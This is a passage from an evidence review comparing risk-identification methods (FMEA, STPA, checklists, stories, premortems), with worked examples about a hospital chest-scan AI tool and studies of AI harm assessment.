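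*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two FMEA hazards. Of the 30 different hazards in total, only FMEA found 8 and only STPA found 11.

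FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed. At least for one analysis of one fairly simple system, this counts against the claim, often made by STPA's supporters, that it finds everything the older methods find and more. The two methods also found similar types of hazard. Only STPA found problems of interaction between components that the other method missed, as its supporters would expect, but there were only two, judging by the study's percentages. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error, possibly because the driver has little to do in this system.

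STPA gave a better account of causes than the FMEA. It required analysts to consider missing, wrong and late signals each time, so they described communication faults in more detail. They also rated a missing crash warning as negligible, reasoning that the automatic brakes would still work. NOPSEMA warns against dismissing hazards for such reasons, but the analysts kept this one on the list.

In 2007, Tor Stålhane and Guttorm Sindre ran an experiment to see whether misuse cases or FMEA tables found more hazards when each was combined with diagrams of the system's uses. The misuse cases did better. Sindre had helped to invent them, so an independent repetition would be useful. But the result is plausible, because a diagram that shows people doing things may make it easier to think of their mistakes than a table of failures does.

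In all three comparisons, everyone worked from some description of the system. The studies can therefore help someone choose between system-model methods, but they can't show that these methods find more than unaided imagination does.

### Applications to machine learning

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text, to find out whether methods designed for machinery could also find social and ethical risks. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated such software, and then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the software to make art.

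In the first stage, developers pass the data through a series of filters. For each filter, the researchers considered what would happen if it did nothing, too little, too much or something unintended. They identified 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by certain social groups. The finished software would then respond badly to those words, and artists from those groups might stop using it. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had described this problem before.

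The STPA of the same stage also produced 22 results, including the problem with new words. It added several that concerned people instead of filters. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them to the product team too late to be useful. Someone who looked only at the model or only at the data would have no reason to think of this.

The lost words are a good example of what both methods can find, because they came to light through an ordinary question about a boring component. But we can't tell from this example how much the methods missed. Rismani and colleagues had no comparison group, and they judged for themselves which risks were new. They had also shown the artists a taxonomy of harms before discussing what might go wrong, so a published list had already influenced some of the material. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems fair.

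### The cost of the analysis

The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the workshops and interviews. None of the analyses was meant to be complete.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the amount of material in an STPA can grow exponentially. If the hospital's diagram has six control actions and the team asks about four kinds of error for each, there are 24 questions. The answers may depend on conditions such as whether it is night or whether the tool is working. Five such yes-or-no conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so considering them all would mean answering 24 × 32 = 768 questions. The framework uses language models for the repetitive parts, which could save a lot of typing, although the team would still have to check the results.

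A hospital that chooses the shorter SWIFT workshop over FMEA saves four hours but could miss serious risks. At the warfarin service, the FMEA workshop gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further work. The SWIFT list partly matched five of these and missed the other seven, including recording the wrong dose. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a SWIFT study that might suggest the shorter method is good enough. Groups found 102 non-operative risks to surgical patients, and the 20 most important recommendations were thought to address about 75 per cent of the total estimated risk. However, that total could include only the risks the groups had found.

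Companies that develop AI may find even a short analysis difficult. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about FMEA and STPA. Most liked the structure, but a product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change how they reward engineers. The interviewees had seen the steps but had not used them on a real project.

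### Systems that change

A diagram describes a system at one moment. The hospital's supplier may update the tool every few months, and emergency doctors may start to treat the ranks as diagnoses without telling anyone. After either change the diagram is wrong, and a team that relies on it could miss the new risk. Some systems never have a good diagram. One researcher in the interviews said it was very difficult "to get people to write down a model of the entire system".

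Safety engineers reply that the record helps when something changes. STPA links each safety requirement to a hazard and a loss, so a team that replaces the scanner can look up the scenarios that involve it without repeating the whole analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents a version of STPA for AI, based on three case studies and a trial with graduate students, and lists accounting for changes over time among the method's benefits. This works well for changes that somebody announces. To notice the emergency doctors' new habit, the hospital would have to watch how people use the tool. It would then need to add the habit to the diagram.

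### Social effects

Several of the practitioners doubted that these methods could deal with social harms. One described FMEA as "very agnostic to the socio-technical context". They thought STPA was better, because it begins with the people affected and what they value. But an ethicist warned that analysts would have to replace social life with simplified stand-ins, and others wondered how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm.

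According to *E-LENS* (2025), a loss in STPA can be anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, including a loss of fairness or reputation. The study of image software supports this reply, since it found many social risks without changing either method. But somebody has to name the losses at the start. For the first two stages, Rismani and colleagues chose six: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They left out loss of income, although they mention elsewhere that artists worried about their livelihoods. They also left out how developers obtained the images, so the analysis could not cover artists' complaints about the use of their work without permission. A published list of harms, or a few stories by artists, would probably have filled both gaps before the diagrams were drawn.

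### General-purpose models

The practitioners were also unsure how either method would work for a model with no defined use, or with a great many. The chest-scan tool has one job, and the team can draw the queue it works in. A language model may write advertisements in one company and summarise medical records in another. Its developers also can't describe its inner workings the way an engineer could describe an engine's because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, training produces those workings and there is no blueprint showing what each part is for.

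One answer is to diagram the system around the model and show the model as a single box. Rismani and colleagues did this with the image software and found many risks without knowing much about the model. But their results for the last stage apply to artists, so a developer would need separate diagrams for advertisers, teachers, and uses its customers have not yet invented.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* avoids this problem by starting from what a model can do instead of from one use. It favours breadth over depth, on the principle that a mediocre answer to the right question is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is probably the right choice for a developer that can't know its customers. But it replaces the diagram with a taxonomy, and an assessor may again miss whatever the taxonomy leaves out.

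## Do scenarios find risks that checklists miss?

A checklist can miss a risk because nobody listed it, as with the month-long wait for low-ranked scans. It can also include a risk that its user doesn't recognise in their own system, as when a team reads "overreliance and unsafe use" without thinking of the emergency doctors. Scenarios might help with either problem, but the evidence is better that they help people recognise listed risks.

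A fair test would have several groups use scenarios and several use a checklist, give them all equal time on the same system, and score them against a set of known risks. The comparison at the warfarin service did not have several groups for each method. Software engineers ran something close to this test in the 1990s. The relevant AI studies compare scenarios with a short lesson, other scenarios or published lists, so each result has to be read in light of what was compared.

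### Software inspection

Reviewers often look for faults in a program's specification before anyone writes the program. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

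Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control document, none of which they had planted. They could therefore calculate what share of the known faults each team detected. Studies of AI risk rarely have such a measure of coverage.

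Every reviewer received a short taxonomy of faults. It separated omissions, such as a missing function, from mistakes in what the author had written, such as ambiguous or inconsistent information. The rest depended on the method:

- Ad hoc reviewers received nothing else and searched in whatever way they liked.
- Checklist reviewers all received the same detailed questions, which the researchers had taken from several industrial checklists and arranged under the taxonomy's headings.
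- Scenario reviewers received step-by-step procedures for finding particular classes of fault, such as inconsistent data types. Each member of the team had a different procedure.

These scenarios were instructions, not imagined events such as a driver's cruise control failing on a hill. If the hospital used the same method on the specification for its chest-scan tool, one person might check the ranking rules for contradictions while another looked only for missing functions. The second person could well notice that the document has no limit on how long a scan may wait.

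Among both students and professionals, teams using scenarios detected a larger share of the known faults than teams using either of the other methods, and checklist reviewers did no better than ad hoc reviewers. According to Porter's web page at the University of Maryland, scenario reviewers were also no worse at finding faults that their instructions did not cover. This matters because someone who concentrates on one class of fault could easily overlook the others.

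Scenarios beat a checklist here, even though everything a scenario reviewer had to look for was already on the checklist. The researchers had written the procedures by taking items from the checklist and working out how to carry them out. The advantage must therefore have come from how people used those items.

The experiment can't show whether the procedures or the division of work made the difference, because no team split an ordinary checklist into three parts. If the division of work was the cause, the hospital could get much the same benefit by giving each of three people eight of the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains.

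The ad hoc reviewers also had some guidance, since they had the taxonomy. The experiment shows that detailed questions added little to a set of broad headings, which fits Bond and colleagues' finding that category names helped people list their objectives more than sample objectives did. It doesn't show that a checklist is no better than no guidance at all.

The order of the inspections could have favoured the scenarios. The researchers worried that people who had learned the scenario method would keep using it when asked to read ad hoc, so a team that started with scenarios had to continue with them. As a result, 11 of the 15 scenario inspections took place in the second round, when teams had already had some practice, compared with 4 of the 17 ad hoc inspections. Porter and Votta checked for learning and concluded that it did not explain the differences in detection, but they could not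 rule out that the four teams who used only scenarios were more able.

Independent evidence is mixed. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used the original researchers' materials and got partly different results. They also reported difficulties in using the materials with people who had different skills and a different culture. The University of Maryland page describes other groups' repetitions as "consistent with our original findings", which seems to overstate the agreement. The Lucent experiment shows that the result was not limited to students, but two of the original researchers ran it, so it is weaker evidence of whether the advantage would appear elsewhere.

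After reading alone, the reviewers met to combine their results. The meetings produced no net gain because the teams noticed some new faults but left out about as many that individuals had already found. The same may be true of meetings to discuss risks, so each member of the hospital team should write down risks before the meeting, and the team should keep every individual list.

### Entropy as a measure of diversity

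Researchers who study AI harms usually have no equivalent of the 42 known faults. Instead of coverage, they often measure the diversity of the harms that people describe. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of harms that fall into category i, and H is in bits. H is zero if every harm falls into one category, and it rises as people name more categories and spread their answers more evenly over them. H is easier to picture when converted to the effective number of categories, 2ᴴ, which is how many equally common categories would produce the same entropy.

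If the hospital team writes down 20 harms, five each about late diagnosis, privacy, staff skills and cost, the entropy is 2 bits and the effective number of categories is four. If 17 of the 20 harms concern late diagnosis and the other three categories have one each, the list still covers four categories, but the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits and the effective number to 1.8 because most of the harms are in one category.

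Entropy depends on how finely the categories are divided, and it does not measure how serious, likely or relevant a harm is. A team that finds trivial problems spread evenly across several categories will score higher than a team that finds only the one problem that could kill a patient.

### Stories and no stories

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stories widen the range of harms that people think of, using entropy to measure that range. The study randomly assigned 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to three groups of 15. Everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose and limitations. They had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a health tool, such as one that estimates stress from a video of someone's face.

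One group started the task after a tutorial. A second group also read two short stories about the same tool, one in which it helped somebody and one in which it did harm. In a harmful story of this type, a therapist doesn't ask a student about suicide because she trusts an app that has mistaken the student's practised smile for good mental health. The last group explored such stories in a discussion of about 15 minutes with experts simulated by a language model.

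The researchers then sorted the harms into 17 types. The table combines their published figures with totals and effective numbers calculated from them.

| | No stories | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy | 2.33 bits | 2.93 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Effective number of types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
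| Length of session | 30–45 minutes | 40–50 minutes | 45–55 minutes |

The stories hardly changed the number of harms each person described, which was between four and five, but they made the harms more varied. Without stories, 79 per cent of the harms concerned health and well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or privacy. After the discussion, those three types made up 43 per cent, and people also mentioned harms such as financial loss and damage to a culture.

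But the group without stories had a tutorial of about 15 minutes on model cards and ethical issues, with some examples of harm, rather than a checklist. If its members had received the 17 types as a list and described equally many harms of each type, their entropy would have been log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, which is higher than the discussion group's 3.70. People would skip types that seemed irrelevant, but a checklist could plausibly still match the stories on this measure because it shows the reader every type. The study therefore shows that stories can do better than a short lesson, but not whether they can do better than a checklist.

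The group without stories also wrote something close to scenarios, because everyone had to state on the form who uses the tool, what information it receives, what it does with that information and what happens as a result. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of whether reading someone else's story first makes people's own scenarios more varied.

It is also unclear how much of the variety came from the narrative form. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write the stories and instructed it to consider unfair or stereotyped predictions, neglect of cultural differences, use beyond the intended purpose and violations of privacy. Several of these closely resemble the types of harm the researchers later counted. Participants got further hints in the discussion, including questions about bias and misuse, so they may have named more types of harm partly because someone had just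 mentioned them. The study had no group that held the discussion without the stories, which would have helped to separate the effect of the stories from that of the discussion.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the study with 150 simulated participants, again using a language model, and the three conditions ranked in the same order. This is weak confirmation because it shows only how a language model responds to the material. The simulated discussion group read a debate that covered cultural bias and then mentioned cultural harms 34 times, while the other two simulated groups never mentioned them.

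The study had only 45 participants, but the difference between having no stories and having both stories and discussion is probably too large to be chance. Zhao and colleagues report test statistics in the hundreds, which so few people could hardly produce and which probably reflect how many times a computer resampled the data. A rough calculation from the published counts is more informative. Entropy was 0.60 bits higher with stories alone than without stories, and 1.37 bits higher with stories and discussion. If every harm were an independent observation, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.17 bits. Harms that one person describes are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the effect of stories alone is much less certain than the effect of stories with discussion.

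The count of 17 types is also fragile, because four of them appear only once in the discussion group's answers and the two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reaching all 17 also doesn't mean covering every category in the study. The full list includes environmental harm, which is missing from the results for all three groups, so the 17 are apparently the types that at least one person mentioned. Environmental harm is also missing from the stories in Kieslich and colleagues' news study, so people may seldom identify it through stories, even when their answers are otherwise varied.

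Some of the new harms may have had little to do with the tool. Zhao and colleagues quote one comment about a biased recruiting system and another about faked explicit videos, both from people who had stories. Both harms are real, but a hospital assessing its own health tool would have to discard them.

### Ordinary stories and surprising ones

A form can contain the right question and still fail because the person filling it in doesn't think about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this happening at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI). Over about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, they watched data scientists ignore most of the assessment templates that a governance team had carefully prepared. One team filled them in afterwards to satisfy its clients. Another data scientist, when the researchers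 asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about racist or sexist software had led people to see such problems as somebody else's. They therefore designed "sticky stories", meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's own project. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. Only one employee, David, uses the accessible lift, so the software gives it low priority and delays repairs until it breaks down and traps him for hours.

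In the experiment, 29 practitioners examined their own machine-learning projects using two parts of Microsoft's assessment template, one on the allocation of resources and opportunities and the other on output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. For each part, they were asked who could be affected, which demographic groups needed attention and how the system might affect them. Everyone completed one part without stories. For the other, they read either sticky stories or ordinary ones, which a language model had written from a single simple instruction. Judging from the averages, 13 people read ordinary stories and 16 read sticky ones.

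| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first part, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second part, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| New subcategories of harm in second part | 0.5 | 1.9 |

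Of these AI studies, this one comes closest to including a checklist, because every participant had a form with fixed questions. It compares the form alone with the form plus stories, but doesn't test stories alone. That comparison is realistic for an organisation that already has a template and is deciding whether to add scenarios.

One participant first answered the question about stereotyping with "I don't think this applies to this system". After reading a story, the participant recognised that something similar could happen in their spouse's home country, and added harms of that kind. Stereotyping was already on the form, so the story gave the participant a reason to take an existing category seriously rather than revealing a missing one.

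A story can be useful even if the reader doesn't believe it. Another participant, who worked on software that writes code, thought fairness was irrelevant to the project and at first listed no harms. The stories seemed implausible to this person, but they prompted a more modest concern that the software might work less well on code written by people who don't use English.

The people with ordinary stories gained very little. They spent less than a minute longer on the second part than on the first, listed slightly fewer harms and rarely added a new category. Some skimmed the stories, and one asked if they could copy and paste from them. The small gain is evidence against the idea that narrative alone helps people find risks.

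The ordinary stories may have been poor examples, though. In a separate check of 240 stories, done mostly by a language model, only 2 per cent of the ordinary ones counted as concrete, compared with all of the sticky ones. Sticky stories were also more often surprising (78 per cent against 35) and severe (99 per cent against 68). A vague paragraph about how a system might disadvantage some users lacks the characters and plot that Kieslich and colleagues ask people to invent. Since the sticky stories differed in several ways at once, the experiment can't show whether surprise, severity or detail made the difference.

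The software that wrote the sticky stories also used a taxonomy. It combined each harm in a fixed set, such as unequal access to opportunities, with different groups of people, including groups that developers often overlook. It then rewrote the results to make them more surprising and picked the most severe. The ordinary stories did not go through this process. Some of the sticky stories' advantage may therefore come from this systematic search, which their readers did not see.

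Zhao and colleagues found more benefit from simple stories, possibly because their participants already had an interest in AI ethics or had taken a course in it. Nahar and colleagues looked for people who had neither. The five participants in their study who already promoted responsible AI did about equally well with either type of story. A dramatic story might therefore help a busy software supplier a lot but add little for a motivated safety team at the hospital.

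Time is another possible explanation. Reading two stories of about 175 words takes roughly two minutes, so people with sticky stories spent most of their extra time thinking and talking. One participant asked for three more stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. On average, people with sticky stories worked twice as long as people with ordinary ones and found three and a half times as many new subcategories. At the same rate as the others, they would have found only twice as many, so the extra time could explain a good part of the difference but not all of it. A manager who returned the form with a warning like Bond and colleagues', that something important was missing, might achieve part of what the stories did with much less effort.

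The part without stories always came first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a story from the effects of practice or fatigue. This is less of a problem for the comparison between sticky and ordinary stories, because both came second. The people who later read sticky stories had also spent less time on the first part, but the effect remained when the researchers allowed for this. A bigger limitation is that both parts of the form concerned fairness. People found more kinds of unfairness, but the experiment didn't test whether stories would also help them find a security flaw or a dangerous backlog.

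### Generated scenarios and published lists

Language models can write far more scenarios than a group of people could in a meeting. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early framework for using them this way. It makes a table with the people a system could affect in the rows and the ways it could go wrong in the columns, then turns each cell into an unfinished story. In one story, the reader is a job applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly rejected, and has to complete a sentence about how this might cause harm. Ninety-eight paid online workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, completed such stories for five uses of AI, including disease diagnosis. Together they produced 4,113 answers, about 7 per cent of which made no sense or described no harm.

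The online workers and GPT-3 found about the same number of different harms, and together they found more than either did alone. For disease diagnosis, the workers found an average of 8.2 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 found 7.7, and the combined answers contained 11.0. But the combined set had twice as many answers, so it would probably have contained more kinds of harm even if they had all come from one source. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiment compared two sources of answers, and neither used a checklist. Nine specialists in responsible AI who looked at the results found harms they thought they would have missed, though they warned that somebody would have to review them all.

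When Buçinca and colleagues mentioned a particular kind of harm in the unfinished story, such as financial strain, the answers contained more harm of that kind. The harms a scenario exercise finds therefore depend partly on the categories its designer puts into the prompt.

This matters for the largest comparison between scenarios and lists. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied workplace AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. They took descriptions of 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations and had a language model write up to five risk scenarios for each, producing 8,356 in total. They then extended an existing taxonomy until it covered all of these scenarios and 233 real incidents and documented failures. They compared the resulting 15 categories with ten published risk classifications, including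 the AI Risk Repository. The table shows some of the results.

| Category | Generated scenarios | Published classifications with a full match, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions by the agent | 2,558 | 2 |
| Operational failures | 744 | 0 |
| Physical risks | 467 | 7 |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 9 |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 0 |
| Risks to the functioning of society | 34 | 7 |

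Of the ten classifications, eight left out operational failures and seven left out strategic failures. The rest covered them only in part. These two categories contain 1,037 scenarios, about one in eight. This looks like the best evidence so far that scenarios can find risks that lists leave out.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Operational and strategic failures are mainly problems for the organisation, and only one of Leone de Castris's two definitions of risk covers such problems. A classification that concentrates on harm to people may omit these failures on purpose because they are outside its scope. A company could find them in an ordinary business risk register.

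A small test in the same study also suggests that the gaps are narrower than they look. Twenty-six workers each classified five risks using the new taxonomy and two older ones, and could answer that no category fit well. Out of 130 classifications per taxonomy, they failed three times with the new one (a 97.7 per cent success rate) and four or five times with each older one (96 to 97 per cent).

But the fit was often vague. Workers using the AI Risk Repository's domains put 52 per cent of the risks into "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor who took part thought that the Repository emphasised the technical failure in a case of wrongly prescribed medicine, while the new taxonomy made the danger to the patient clear. The chest-scan team had the same difficulty with "lack of capability or robustness". A list can be broad enough to cover almost every scenario without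 helping anyone think of one.

Someone who relied on these scenarios alone would have missed risks that past incidents or a published list would have revealed. None of the 8,356 scenarios concerned geopolitical and security risks, a category that La Malfa and colleagues created because of real incidents. Only 34 concerned the functioning of society and 30 the environment, although seven of the ten published classifications fully covered the societal category. The researchers attribute the small number of societal scenarios to the model's starting point, which was descriptions of daily tasks at work. A model given a description of a nurse's or manager's tasks is also unlikely to produce scenarios about international conflict.

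Most of the scenarios were not especially original either. On average, workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations 2.96 out of 5 for originality, and a second language model rated the whole set 1.80. The workers' rating is probably the better guide for an employer, because a risk that is common in a language model's training data can still be new to the person doing the job. Neither rating measures how likely the scenarios are.

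The language model also worked through a framework of categories for every task, much as a safety engineer works through a diagram, so the study didn't compare free imagination with lists. The prompt told the model to consider the agent's technical capabilities, its interaction with people and its wider effects. It also told the model to label each scenario with the part of the system or the relationship it came from, such as the relationship between an agent and its goals or between an agent and a worker. La Malfa and colleagues didn't give the same model the same tasks with one of the ten published classifications in place of this framework, so we can't tell how many of the 1,037 operational and strategic failures it would have found from a list.

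## Does it matter which scenario is asked for?

A hospital that decides to use scenarios still has to choose which ones to ask for. Psychologists have tested questions much like some in the published forms, but most of their experiments concerned student assignments, business projects or emergency plans. Many measured how confident people felt afterwards instead of which risks they found, so a large effect in those experiments may have little to do with risk identification.

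### The premortem

The best-known way of asking about failure is the premortem, which *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes as the opposite of a post-mortem. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all are listed. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

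Team members in an ordinary review discuss what might go wrong, whereas in a premortem they discuss what "did go wrong". Klein thinks this makes it safer to voice doubts. In one of his examples, a member of a team preparing software for military planners, who had been silent throughout a long meeting, pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Here the premortem got people to share what they already knew rather than imagine a new risk, which may be just as useful.

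For the chest-scan tool, the leader might say, "It is two years from now, and the hospital has abandoned the tool. Why?" Staff could answer that the supplier went bankrupt, that radiologists stopped trusting the ranks, or that a patient died after a low-ranked scan waited a month. The tool works as designed in the last case, so asking why the project failed covers more than asking why the tool failed. But the hospital will call the project a success if average waits look excellent and nobody connects the late cancer diagnoses with the queue. Staff who are asked to explain a failed project then have little reason to think of the backlog.

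### Where the 30 per cent came from

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to him, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. Certainty mattered more than timing. When people took the event as certain, they wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, puts the increase in the number of reasons at about 30 per cent, but notes that the researchers did not assess their quality.

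Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would therefore list thirteen, and nobody knows whether the extra three were any good. Klein's word "correctly" has no basis in the experiment. The claim changed again in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a paper from a group of contractors at American nuclear and energy sites. It cites Klein's article as evidence that the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30 per cent, although that figure was an increase in the number of reasons people listed.

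The 1989 result supports one part of the premortem, which is telling people that the failure is certain. It gives less support to asking them to imagine that they are already in the future. Asking "The tool will definitely fail. Why?" might work about as well.

Some evidence suggests that tense affects how people imagine events. In *Prototypical prospection*, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) asked 56 students to describe meeting three homeless people, either in the past year or in the next one. Students who described future meetings rated the three people as more alike (4.38 on a seven-point scale, against 3.64) and as closer to the average homeless person. Seventy-three people who described ordering pizza showed the same pattern. Stereotyped futures make unusual risks harder to find. But people describing the real past can draw on memories. In a premortem they look back on invented events,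 so the change of tense may not make their answers any less stereotyped.

### Effects on confidence

Klein later helped test his method. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu. Each student either did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or was in a control group. According to *The premortem*, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list did. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after the students wrote solutions.

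The students who listed only cons were also looking for problems, so assuming failure seems to lower confidence more than simply asking for problems does. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident beforehand, and it doesn't measure how many risks they found.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Only the group that imagined failure lost more confidence than the third group. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the small change in procedure led to better ideas, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, and they left the analysis of the students'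 reasons to later studies.

A larger project, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), did examine the reasons. In its four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and others a good one, while comparison groups either imagined a result without being told which kind or weren't asked to imagine one. Imagining a bad result reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. It also led people to give more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, but didn't make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

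Hospital staff might similarly find it easier to write "the supplier's update broke the tool" than "we never told the emergency doctors what the ranks mean". Both belong on the list, but the hospital can fix the second itself. The effect may be weaker in a team, because a radiologist who is reluctant to criticise radiology may be willing to criticise the emergency department.

### Premortems that counted risks

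The most useful test of the premortem for risk identification is probably in Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which concerns unprecedented and potentially catastrophic risks that are hard to predict. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced managers and engineers learned either the premortem or brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a fuse to a torpedo. The existing torpedo exploded when it hit a ship, and the new fuse would set it off nearby.

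The plan came from a real case, so the researchers could check whether the teams named the hard-to-predict problems that the original project had missed. A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, suggested better changes to the plan, and more often named the problems from the real case.

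Few studies of scenario questions come this close to measuring coverage, but 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams of that size. A premortem also changes how people answer, as well as the question. In Klein's version, people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas a few confident people can dominate a brainstorming session. Porter and Votta's software reviewers lost about as many faults in their meetings as they gained, so writing alone could explain some of the premortem's advantage. If it does, the hospital could get that part of the benefit by having people write alone about misuse or the best case.

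*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms looked for possible fraud. Those who used a premortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to asking about misuse, since a fraudster deliberately misuses a company's systems. Both groups were looking for fraud, so the experiment shows that the way of asking about misuse can matter, but not what the auditors would have found if nobody had mentioned fraud.

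EFCOG also reports on the everyday use of premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, where teams held 39 of them. Each took about three hours and produced 32 risks on average. EFCOG concludes that the technique is far more efficient than others, but gives no comparable figures for any other technique. Of the 425 risks that projects carried into their risk registers, 313 came from premortems and 112 from later reviews, in which teams went through the project one element at a time, often guided by lists of topics.

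The premortems came first, so they picked up the obvious risks, and the 112 risks found later are more informative. These made up about a quarter of the total, and roughly the same proportion were serious as in the premortems. The teams knew more about their projects by then, which may explain why they found some of these risks, but a team that stopped after the premortem would have missed them.

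### Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

People don't always act on the problems they list. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams developing computer games over a year. Each team named about 18 reasons its game might fail. One of the main themes was that the games were too complex, but few teams then simplified them.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, had found something similar in five experiments on when people expect to finish a task. In the first, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks. One group described a best-case scenario for completing it, another a worst case and a third a realistic one. All the students then said when they would finish if their scenario came true, and when they really expected to finish.

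| Average per student | Best case | Realistic scenario | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Finishing time if the scenario came true | 2.4 days early | 1.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Student's own prediction | 1.5 days early | 1.1 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Student's rating of plausibility, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.2 |

The first row matters most for risk identification. Students who wrote a worst case mentioned about twelve times as many problems as those who wrote a realistic scenario. This is partly inevitable, because the researchers told the worst-case group to assume that things would go as badly as possible. But it also shows that students could easily think of half a dozen problems and mostly left them out unless asked.

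The realistic scenarios looked much like the best cases. This is a concern for forms such as the New Zealand questionnaire, which limits even the worst case to what could "realistically arise", because an official's idea of what is realistic may already exclude most of what could go wrong.

The students' own predictions hardly differed between the groups, so writing down almost six problems had not made the worst-case group more cautious. Two-thirds of the students finished later than they had predicted. None expected to miss the deadline, but one in five did.

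In the second experiment, 107 students wrote three scenarios each. The researchers asked only that each scenario differ from the earlier ones. The first scenario mentioned about one problem on average, and the second and third almost two each. Together the three averaged 4.6 problems, some of which may have been repeats. A single worst-case scenario in the first experiment contained more. Asking for more scenarios therefore helped, but asking directly for a worst case seems to have worked better.

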